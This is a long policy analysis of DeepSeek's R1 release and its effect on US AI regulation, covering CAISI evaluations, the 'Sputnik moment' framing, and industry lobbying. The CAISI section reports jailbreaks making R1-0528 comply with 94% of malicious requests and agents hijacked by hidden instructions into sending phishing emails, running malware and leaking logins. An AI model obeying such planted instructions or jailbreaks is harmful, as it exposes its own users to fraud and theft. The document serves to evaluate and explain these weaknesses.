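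Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, raised a different concern, that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", The Sun (Malaysia) reported. He was in Paris to present the first International AI Safety Report, shortly before the AI Action Summit.

Amodei told Schneider that if the United States were two years ahead of China, its companies might spend six months of that lead making their systems safe, but if the two countries were level, neither would dare to pause. He said it was "absolutely correct" that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed itself down, and he saw chip controls as a way to keep the lead without giving up caution. Concern about the dangers of AI can therefore lead someone to support a policy aimed at China.

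Bengio's warning that a rival's success could make OpenAI less careful is about how people react to R1, so R1's test results can't confirm or refute it. OpenAI would become less careful only if its managers cut testing or governments excused them from it. Officials who treated R1 purely as a reason to hurry would make this more likely.

### Weights that nobody can recall

DeepSeek could add a filter to its own chat service but not to the copies of R1 that other people had downloaded. Within days of the release, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the chip company Cerebras were offering R1 on their own platforms. The R Street Institute concluded that restrictions inside the United States would have little effect on use elsewhere and recommended secure hosting, like Microsoft's, instead of a ban.

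Better refusal training would not have solved this problem. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of another Chinese model, points out that people who run open weights themselves can bypass the safeguards, however robust. Its tests therefore give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse such a model.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Amodei told Schneider that the distinction between open and closed models was mostly a red herring. He did not want China to get a very powerful model, whether through theft or publication, but was not concerned about either for a weaker one. That seems right about R1, which few people in early 2025 thought capable of causing a catastrophe. But a developer has to test whether a model is too dangerous to publish before releasing it, because a later test cannot change the decision.

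### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

Eight months after R1's release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the US government's own tests. CAISI, known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

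NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It found that:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and computer security, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
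- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
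- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

The 94% figure is the best supported of these findings. R1-0528 was the safest of the three DeepSeek models in this test, so the original R1 did no better. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, without DeepSeek's filter. Its result is close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek reported for R1 alone, even though CAISI had a political reason to find fault with the model and DeepSeek had a commercial reason not to.

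The hijacking result concerns agents, models that act on a user's behalf by reading email or browsing the web. CAISI explains that an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. "Twelve times" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a ratio can be large when both rates are tiny. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one pair of rates, 48% for DeepSeek's V3.1 and 0% for the American models. This is a serious defect that exposes DeepSeek's own users to harm.

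The ratio for political narratives sounds more dramatic than the underlying rates. CAISI used 190 politically sensitive questions. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 followed misleading party narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Because CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, the slant must be in the model itself. Hosting R1 in Virginia would protect users' data but would not remove the slant.

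On dangerous ability, the evidence points away from DeepSeek. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for the same models on two tests of computer-security skill, here as percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |

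R1 was the oldest model in the group, which explains part of its low score. But OpenAI's gpt-oss also has open weights, and it beat all three DeepSeek models on both tests. On these results, the fear that anyone can download a capable hacking assistant applies more to gpt-oss than to DeepSeek's models.

### DeepSeek V4 and the return of safeguard tests

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. To combine nine benchmarks into one measure, it borrowed a method from the design of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

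$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, then put ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks had suggested a lag of about two months.

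V4 was also cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reverses CAISI's finding on cost from the previous September. The V4 evaluation shows how far behind China was, but it reports no results on refusals, hijacking or political narratives, so it doesn't show whether V4 was any safer than R1.

In July 2026, CAISI tested safeguards again in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models tested, including V4, but far more than the American ones. CAISI notes that this test measures whether a model complies and in how much detail, not whether the information is accurate. GLM-5.2 also resisted every publicly known hijacking attack in the test, so not all Chinese models share the weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's agents.

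### What the findings imply for rules on developers

The best-supported finding about R1 is that its safeguards were weak, which is a reason to regulate every developer. A government could set a maximum rate of compliance with malicious requests and require all developers to meet it. American developers would also have had to show that their models met the limit, since those models complied with 8% of such requests in CAISI's test. DeepSeek's filter shows that a large improvement is feasible for models that companies host. The limit would do less for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away.

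Dangerous abilities would justify stronger measures, such as tests before release, but R1 itself gave little evidence of them. Such measures would apply mainly to American companies, because their models are the most capable. Critics can fairly object that the measures would not bind DeepSeek. But if Chinese open models follow American ones by about eight months, testing American models would also give a government early notice of what anyone will soon be able to download.

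Chinese influence has almost no bearing on the duties of OpenAI or Google. The natural remedies for it are limits on which models officials use, and the American and allied bans on DeepSeek's products were based largely on fears about data and security.

CAISI's report covers all three subjects, but its summary opens with DeepSeek lagging behind American models "in performance, cost, security and adoption". This presents weak safeguards as another way in which the Chinese competitor is behind. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, went further in the statement NIST published with the results, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that the weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He did mention standards, but as a means of keeping American leadership. On his reading, a company that replaces R1 with an American model has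 dealt with the danger, and American developers don't need to change anything.

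## How officials and companies explained R1

American politicians explained R1 to the public long before CAISI published its tests in September 2025. Most did so in the two weeks from 26 January, and most described the model as a sign that China was catching up.

### The first statements

On the weekend before the shares fell, two technology industry figures used phrases that politicians soon repeated. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump ally, posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", as quoted in Steidler's *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*. Two days earlier he had called the model "a profound gift to the world". Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, called DeepSeek a "wake up call" but said it did not change the strategy. He thought the United States should "race faster" and tighten its controls on chips, according to Fox Business's *Trump crypto czar praises ending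 of Biden-era executive order*.

Leading politicians gave these accounts over the next three days:

| Speaker | Account of R1 | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, president | A cheaper method, and a "wake-up call" for industry | Companies "laser-focused on competing to win" |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | Proof that the AI race "will be very competitive" | Support for the revocation of Biden's order |
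| Chuck Schumer, Democratic leader in the Senate | AI's "Sputnik moment" | Bipartisan laws and investment |
| Karoline Leavitt, White House press secretary | A wake-up call, after Biden "sat on its hands" | Restored "American dominance" |
| Mike Rounds, Republican senator | A move by a "very aggressive" China | Incentives to build in the United States |
| John Cornyn, Republican senator | "Good news", if the claims were true | American companies building on DeepSeek's work |
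| Mark Warner, Democratic senator | Unproven, with "security concerns" | Keeping the best American models out of China's hands |

The senators' remarks, except Schumer's, come from Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). It also reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed Biden's AI policies for DeepSeek's progress. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, also called R1 a wake-up call, according to the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 1*.

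In the table's remarks, no one calls for safety duties on American developers. Warner came closest, but he was worried about who would get hold of American models rather than what American companies might build.

Schumer's silence on safety is the most surprising. In 2023 he had convened nine forums on AI for senators, one of them about catastrophic risks. On 27 January 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a short speech in the Congressional Record, he warned that without leadership from Congress "we are going to fall behind". The next day, in a longer speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he called R1 "jarring" but said it was nothing compared with what would happen if China were first to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board. He mentioned no danger from AGI itself. He also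 referred to "today's announcement from China", although R1 had been out for a week. The news that reached the Senate floor on 27 January was the app's success and the fall in shares.

Leavitt's account, in Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025), is in some tension with Cruz's. She said Biden had allowed China to develop its AI, while Cruz said Biden had held back American companies. Both charges could be true, but Axios points out that Biden had repeatedly restricted China's access to advanced chips. Leavitt also said the National Security Council was looking into the security implications of DeepSeek's work.

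### Trump's good news

Trump was more cheerful about R1 than "wake-up call" suggests. He made the remark at a dinner for House Republicans in Miami on 27 January, after the stock exchanges had closed. According to the official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), he first praised his revocation of Biden's "destructive" AI regulations, which he said would let companies focus on "being the best, not just being the most woken". He then said that "over the last couple of days" he had been reading about a Chinese company with a cheaper method. Four times he called this "a positive" or "a positive development", if true, because American companies could use the method too and spend less. He finished by promising to "unleash our tech companies".

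In Miami, Trump spoke about R1 and the revocation together but did not claim that R1 had prompted it. Sacks explicitly linked the two that day.

On 7 February a reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security. He said "No" and called cheaper AI "a very good development, not a bad development" (*Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan*, 2025). The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours open markets in technology, saw this as a possible break with Congress, where both parties tended to put security ahead of commerce. On the day of the Miami dinner, an Axios headline had paired a remark by Trump with an attack on China by Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House (*Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"*, 2025). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that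 national-security officials would be much less pleased with DeepSeek than people interested in the technology.

The president thought a Chinese advance could benefit American companies by lowering their costs, so he did not treat R1 purely as a competition shock. But neither lower costs nor rivalry with China gave him a reason to ask those companies for safety tests.

### OpenAI's response

On the Monday night, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price" and wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He promised much better models and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* notes that he seemed to resist the idea that future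 advances would cost less.

Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and gave free ChatGPT users their first access to a model of this kind. Developers paid $1.10 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million of output, 63% less than the launch price of its predecessor, o1-mini, but twice the price of R1. On the same day Altman told users in an online question session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models.

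On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said that o3-mini would launch in about two weeks and thanked outside safety researchers for testing it. The launch was on schedule, though DeepSeek may have influenced the price and the free access, which he announced on 23 January. His promise to bring releases forward is the sort of reaction that Bengio feared, but o3-mini is not evidence that OpenAI cut its testing to keep up.

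### David Sacks's argument

Sacks gave the fullest case for linking R1 to deregulation. He wrote on 27 January that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and he added, "Obviously not." With his television interviews that week, the argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
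2. China does not bind its own developers in the way that Biden's order bound American ones.
3. The American rules slowed American developers.
4. Removing the rules was therefore right.

Sacks was broadly correct that Chinese developers were close. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he put the American lead at three to six months because R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier. That compares public releases, and the gap between the laboratories may have been wider, since OpenAI had already shown results from o1's successor, o3, in December. PC Gamer reported that Sacks later repeated the estimate and that the White House explained he meant models, not chips. Researchers at Stanford University also concluded that R1 had matched the most advanced American AI in February 2025, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. CAISI later put the lead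 at eight months for DeepSeek's V4, which is longer but still small.

His claim about China is wrong if it means that Chinese developers work without rules. Meyer pointed out at the time that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Regulation also visibly affects R1, which refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025) attributes these refusals to Chinese censorship rules.

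Sacks could fairly have made the narrower claim that China did not impose the same duties as Biden's order. China's rules apply to services offered to the public and are mainly about political content, whereas Biden's order covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The rules had not made R1's downloadable weights safe either, since they gave unsafe answers to most jailbreak requests in DeepSeek's own tests. Hodan Omaar similarly argues in *DeepSeek Is a Reality Check Washington Can't Afford to Get Wrong* that Chinese companies face fewer constraints as they grow. But her examples are mergers and partnerships, and the American rules she objects to are mostly antitrust rules, which Trump's revocation did not affect.

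The claim that the safety rules slowed American companies is the weakest part of this explanation. Sacks told Fox News that the order "imposed over 100 pages of burdens and regulations on our AI companies", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site. Much of that text told federal agencies what to study or write. Developers only had to file reports, and a model of R1's size fell far below the reporting threshold. OpenAI also released o1 while the order was in force.

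Sacks also gave other explanations for China's progress. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models, and he accepted that it had found more efficient methods. He also said American companies had become complacent and had "wasted a lot of time" on diversity programmes. If these explanations are right, a company could have lost its lead even if it had no government paperwork to complete.

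If paperwork had delayed an American release by two weeks, that would have used up roughly a sixth of a three-month lead, or a thirteenth of a six-month one. Sacks gave no estimate of the delay, and a reporting requirement need not cause any, because engineers can keep training a model while someone else writes the report. He may have feared that reporting would grow into licensing, which could delay releases by months. That is a reasonable worry about future rules, but R1 is not evidence for it.

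Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need a fourth, that the time saved was worth more than the information the government gave up. Someone who valued early warning of a model's ability to help with biological weapons could accept everything Sacks said about China and still want to keep the order. Amodei, who also wanted the United States to stay ahead, called for stricter chip controls in an essay that month. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks was still making much the same case in July 2026, about another Chinese model.

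### The Sputnik comparison

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A second satellite followed a month later, and in December the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad. The United States put its own satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. That year President Dwight Eisenhower set up the defence research agency ARPA and the space agency NASA, and signed a law funding more teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. He argued that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and security, according to RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from a British defence institute.

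People who call R1 a Sputnik moment claim that a rival has shown it can beat the United States at something important, and that the country should respond with a national effort, as it did in 1958. They also imply that the effort will succeed. Schumer made this explicit when he reminded the Senate that Sputnik had started a space race "and America won". The comparison leaves little room for caution, because people don't remember Sputnik as a lesson about making American rockets safer.

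The Sputnik comparison leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what the effort should be. Schumer wanted laws and public investment, much like those of 1958. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, asked for tighter chip controls and more electricity for data centres. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, concentrated on research, energy and talent when he told a House committee in April 2025 what DeepSeek meant for the United States. Sacks wanted fewer rules, which was not really part of Eisenhower's response to Sputnik.

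Several analysts rejected the comparison with Sputnik within weeks. The simplest objection is that R1 matched a model OpenAI had already released, whereas no American had launched a satellite before Sputnik. Huw Roberts adds in the RUSI commentary that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply them with far more computing power. DeepSeek's founder had said that access to chips was the company's biggest problem.

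Yasir Atalan contrasts R1 with Sputnik in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. Soviet engineers built Sputnik largely without American help, but DeepSeek relied on American chips, and Chinese and American researchers use each other's published work. An advance released as open weights can therefore help both sides, and Atalan calls R1 "a boon for the AI industry". He also describes the race as a series of small steps with no single moment of victory.

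Both analysts rejected the label "Sputnik moment" but still judged R1 by how far it helped China against the United States. Atalan warned that the next breakthrough might deserve the label if the United States did not invest more in infrastructure and open models. Roberts defined a real Sputnik moment as one in which China overtakes American capabilities. He thought this could happen slowly, if Chinese companies put cheap AI to better use in factories and cities, or suddenly, if they succeeded with a different approach such as AI modelled on the brain. Atalan also recommended that the government pay for better tests of AI models, though for bias rather than danger.

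Chinese commentators were also divided about the story. China Daily, a state newspaper, attributed the Sputnik label to the Western media's taste for drama and hoped that the technology would benefit everyone. Yet Graphika, a network-analysis company, reports in *DeepSeek Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters* that Chinese state-linked accounts had been promoting the claim that R1 threatened American dominance. American hawks and Chinese propagandists both had reasons to describe the race as close, even though they hoped for opposite outcomes.

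### Was control always futile?

In *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, a New York Times essay from early February, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that nobody could have contained AI and that both presidents had been foolish to try.

Governments managed to limit nuclear weapons, she argued, because only a few specialists could build a bomb and they needed fissile material that inspectors could watch. She argued that AI is different because its basic ideas date from the 1940s, and the data and expertise have spread around the world. Training a new model is expensive, but the finished weights can fit on a USB stick and anyone can copy them, so neither chip controls nor corporate secrecy could keep a model in one country for long. She suspected that companies had promoted the fear of runaway AI partly to have the government "kneecap" their competitors.

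Tufekci wanted governments to protect computer networks against the attacks that cheap AI would make easier, and to deal with companies and governments that use existing AI to entrench their power or erode people's rights. She thought AI had already passed the important threshold, which she called "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", meaning AI that is cheap and useful enough to change society without matching human ability.

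She is right that no government could recall R1's weights. But copying a finished model does not enable anyone to train a better one, and DeepSeek's complaint about chips suggests that controls can still slow that training. A delay of a year or two would be worth having even if containment eventually fails, particularly if governments used the time to prepare as she recommends.

Tufekci also treats Biden's safety order as part of the same attempt at containment as his chip controls. But the order's reporting duties did not keep AI from anyone. Officials learned from the reports what the largest models could do, which they would need to know to strengthen networks in time. Her argument works better against export controls than against safety tests, although it could easily persuade a reader that both are pointless.

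### Why caution had few supporters

Bengio and a few others treated R1 as a reason for caution, but they had little influence on statements from Washington. An exchange on Fox News shows how easily officials turned a warning into an argument about China. The host played a 2023 clip of Elon Musk saying there was a small chance that AI "will kill us all". Sacks accepted that AI was dangerous and treated the danger as a reason to hurry. According to MRC Free Speech America, he replied that AI was a very powerful technology with military uses, so "we have to do everything we can to win."

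The timing also made a cautious response less likely. In late January, the falling shares and the app's popularity were obvious, while evidence about safeguards was only starting to appear and took some technical knowledge to interpret. Data security was an easier subject for politicians who wanted to warn about Chinese technology. An article in Time compared DeepSeek with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that Congress had already voted to ban unless its owner sold it. That comparison is an argument for restricting a Chinese app, which would require nothing of American developers.

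### Framing in the press and in Congress

Evidence on how journalists covered R1 is mostly based on impressions. The Columbia Journalism Review observed, without giving a count, that many early responses presented R1 as a worrying sign of Chinese competition, and that much of the press did the same, "refracting the story through a geopolitical lens". Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI*, which also gives no count, argues that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, especially early on, when people still disagree about what an event means.

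*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds a cautionary bias in North American news about AI in general, compared with news elsewhere. This counts against the idea that American politicians ignored safety because their newspapers never mentioned it, though it does not show how often journalists treated R1 as a risk signal.

Talk of a race with China was well established in Congress before R1. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, grouped what people said into recurring ideas. One was "AI nationalism", the belief that countries are bound to compete over AI and that the United States should do things its own way. Senators and company representatives both expressed it often. The method does not measure how common these ideas were across Congress, so the study cannot show whether such talk increased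 after R1.

The hearings also show that rivalry with China did not always mean opposition to rules. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, spoke of regulating AI through the "American way of putting things in place". Another speaker cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place", arguing that such state control would harm the public. In those hearings, China was an example of too much regulation, and the proposed alternative was American rules. By January 2025, Sacks was arguing for fewer rules at home on the grounds that China would obviously not restrain its developers.

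## Deregulation and promotion of American AI

When Sacks cited DeepSeek on 27 January 2025 as a reason for fewer rules, Trump had already revoked Biden's order and told officials to undo what agencies had built on it. During the rest of the year, the administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. These measures fall into three classes, according to how much R1 could have had to do with them:

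- **Decided earlier:** those responsible had committed themselves before share prices fell on 27 January, when most politicians first took notice of R1.
- **Justified by rivalry:** supporters pointed to DeepSeek or to China in general, but they also had older reasons for wanting the measure.
- **Plausibly changed by R1:** the measure responds to something particular about R1, such as its open weights, and goes beyond earlier policy.

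| Date in 2025 | Measure | Legal force | Mention of DeepSeek or China | Effect on developers' safety duties | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Stargate | None (private investment) | China, in Trump's speech only | None | Decided earlier |
| 23 January | Executive Order 14179 | Binds federal agencies | Neither | Removes remains of Biden's policy | Decided earlier |
| 8 May | Senate hearing on the AI race | None | Both | None | Justified by rivalry |
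| 22 May | House vote to suspend state AI laws | None (Senate removed it) | Neither in the text; supporters cited China | Would have blocked state duties | Justified by rivalry |
| 3 June | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Reorganises an office | "Adversaries" | None | Decided earlier in outline; work on foreign models plausibly changed by R1 |
| 23 July | AI Action Plan | Recommendations to agencies | China only | Adds none; discourages state duties | Mixed |
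| 11 December | Order against state AI laws | Binds federal agencies, not states | Neither | Threatens state duties | Justified by rivalry |

### Decisions made before the fall

OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate the day after R1's release. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion immediately. The announcement says the project will "secure American leadership in AI" but does not mention China.

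When he presented the project at the White House, Trump (2025) said that "China is a competitor, and others are competitors" (*Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*). He added that the money would normally have gone abroad, particularly to China, and promised emergency declarations to help the companies generate electricity. Neither the speech nor the investment changed anyone's safety duties.

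Stargate was also well under way by then. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, told the same audience that builders were already at work on ten buildings in Texas, each half a million square feet. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, recalled promising Trump $100 billion the month before, and said the partners had signed their agreement the previous day. R1 came out the day they signed, so they could not have planned Stargate in response to it.

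Two days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required three presidential advisers, including Sacks, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that hindered the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

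This order was a setback for AI safety policy because it targeted what remained of Biden's safety programme. It does not mention DeepSeek or China. Its stated grounds are barriers to innovation, "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas", which were themes of Trump's election campaign.

The White House has since given two accounts of when it revoked Biden's order. The December 2025 order attributes the revocation to Order 14179, but the Action Plan places it "on day one". The Action Plan is right, because Order 14179 refers to Biden's order as already revoked. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of the relevant part of the US Code, records that Order 14148 revoked it on 20 January. Orders 14148 and 14179 both came before the fall in share prices, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument about R1.

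R1 may have reinforced the turn away from safety rules, but it did not start it. Stargate and Order 14179 came after R1's release, and Sacks or Altman may well have been following DeepSeek, which had published V3 in December. But Trump's party had promised the revocation the previous summer, and Trump said in Miami that he had only just begun reading about the Chinese method. He had probably started after signing the order.

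Federal promotion of AI also predated R1. Biden signed an order on building AI infrastructure for American economic competitiveness on 14 January, six days before R1's release, according to Counsel Stack. Trump kept that goal but replaced the order with his own in July.

### How three companies used R1

The drafting of the action plan was the first real opportunity for R1 to affect domestic policy. The White House's science office asked the public for proposals in February and received more than 8,700 replies, according to TechTarget. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied in March, when DeepSeek was already well known in the industry.

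OpenAI used R1 to argue against state AI laws. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that R1 was noteworthy less for its abilities than "as a gauge of the state of this competition", and concluded that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He argued that state AI laws helped China because officials could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that companies share information with the federal government and let it test their models, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", in return for relief from state laws, including rules on the security of the most advanced models.

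Lehane had a point about enforcement, since California can fine OpenAI far more easily than a company in Hangzhou, and a fine has no effect on model weights that people have already downloaded. But he gave no evidence that state laws had slowed any American model. He cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, most of which were never likely to become law. His one example of a state rule on advanced models was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed four months before R1 came out.

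OpenAI also cited DeepSeek in arguing that it should be allowed to train models on copyrighted works without permission. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, the race would be "effectively over". R1 is a poor example, because its improvement over V3 came mainly from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, not from training on more books and newspapers.

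Most of these proposals were not new, but DeepSeek gave OpenAI a better argument for them. Lehane acknowledged that they came from OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, which the company had first published a week before R1's release, although he had updated the part on copyright.

Anthropic (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson. Like Amodei in February, it reported that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, but it did not consider the model itself a threat. It argued that the government needed to be able to test later American and foreign models quickly, and it asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute.

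Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its own products. It disclosed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. It wrote that the law should require developers to test for critical risks if evidence of them emerged. It had argued for such rules before R1. Anthropic also cared about the AI race, and in the same submission it asked for tighter chip controls and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027.

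Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) does not mention DeepSeek, but Google also asked for a federal law to override state rules on advanced models, and for voluntary government tests. It opposed broad disclosure requirements and argued that developers should not be responsible for their customers' misuse. Google said policymakers had long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", but that this had begun to change under Trump.

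Google's submission is a rough control, because Google had the same commercial interests as OpenAI and made many of the same requests without appealing to R1. Companies would probably have lobbied against state laws in 2025 even if DeepSeek had released nothing.

### The Senate hearing and the moratorium

On 8 May Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". According to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the hearing was about how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. The witnesses were Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. The introduction to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) describes all four as urging a hands-off approach. A recording on Dailymotion shows Cruz asking Altman about DeepSeek.

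Altman had proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models when he last appeared before Congress, in May 2023. This time he warned that ill-considered regulation could slow American companies down, and Fortune (2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before R1's release, which suggests that R1 did not start this change.

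Democrats on the committee also wanted to move quickly on AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, said, "Let's allow these people to do what they do best", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. The hearing had no legal effect, but it showed that senators from both parties now discussed AI mainly as a race.

Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned the United States would lose to China without this moratorium. The moratorium would have been strongly negative for safety, because the federal government had just given up its own safety rules and the bill would have prevented the states from replacing them.

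In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort because she wanted to keep state protections for children and musicians. The moratorium's defeat in a Congress that Republicans controlled shows that fear of China could lose to voters' more immediate concerns and the states' wish to make their own laws.

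Abiri criticizes the reasoning behind the moratorium. He argues that giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if the lead lasts, if the rules slow developers down, and if the extra speed improves security more than the lost oversight harms it. On the first condition, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

R1 makes that condition hard to meet. If Chinese companies catch up faster, the case for hurrying may seem stronger, but any lead it produces will be shorter. Abiri is less convincing when he claims that regulation often speeds up innovation. As he acknowledges, much of the research behind that claim is about environmental rules, and building a cleaner car is not much like testing a language model.

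### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick complaining about regulation "under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

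The institute could never restrict developers, because it tested models only by agreement with them. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that month that his company "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release" its models. He was pleased that the renamed body would keep the voluntary agreements. The renaming did not change any developer's safety duties, so it counts as neither a tightening nor a loosening of regulation.

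The new name fits the January order, which told officials to review everything that came out of Biden's AI policy. The institute's work also changed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also investigate "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems".

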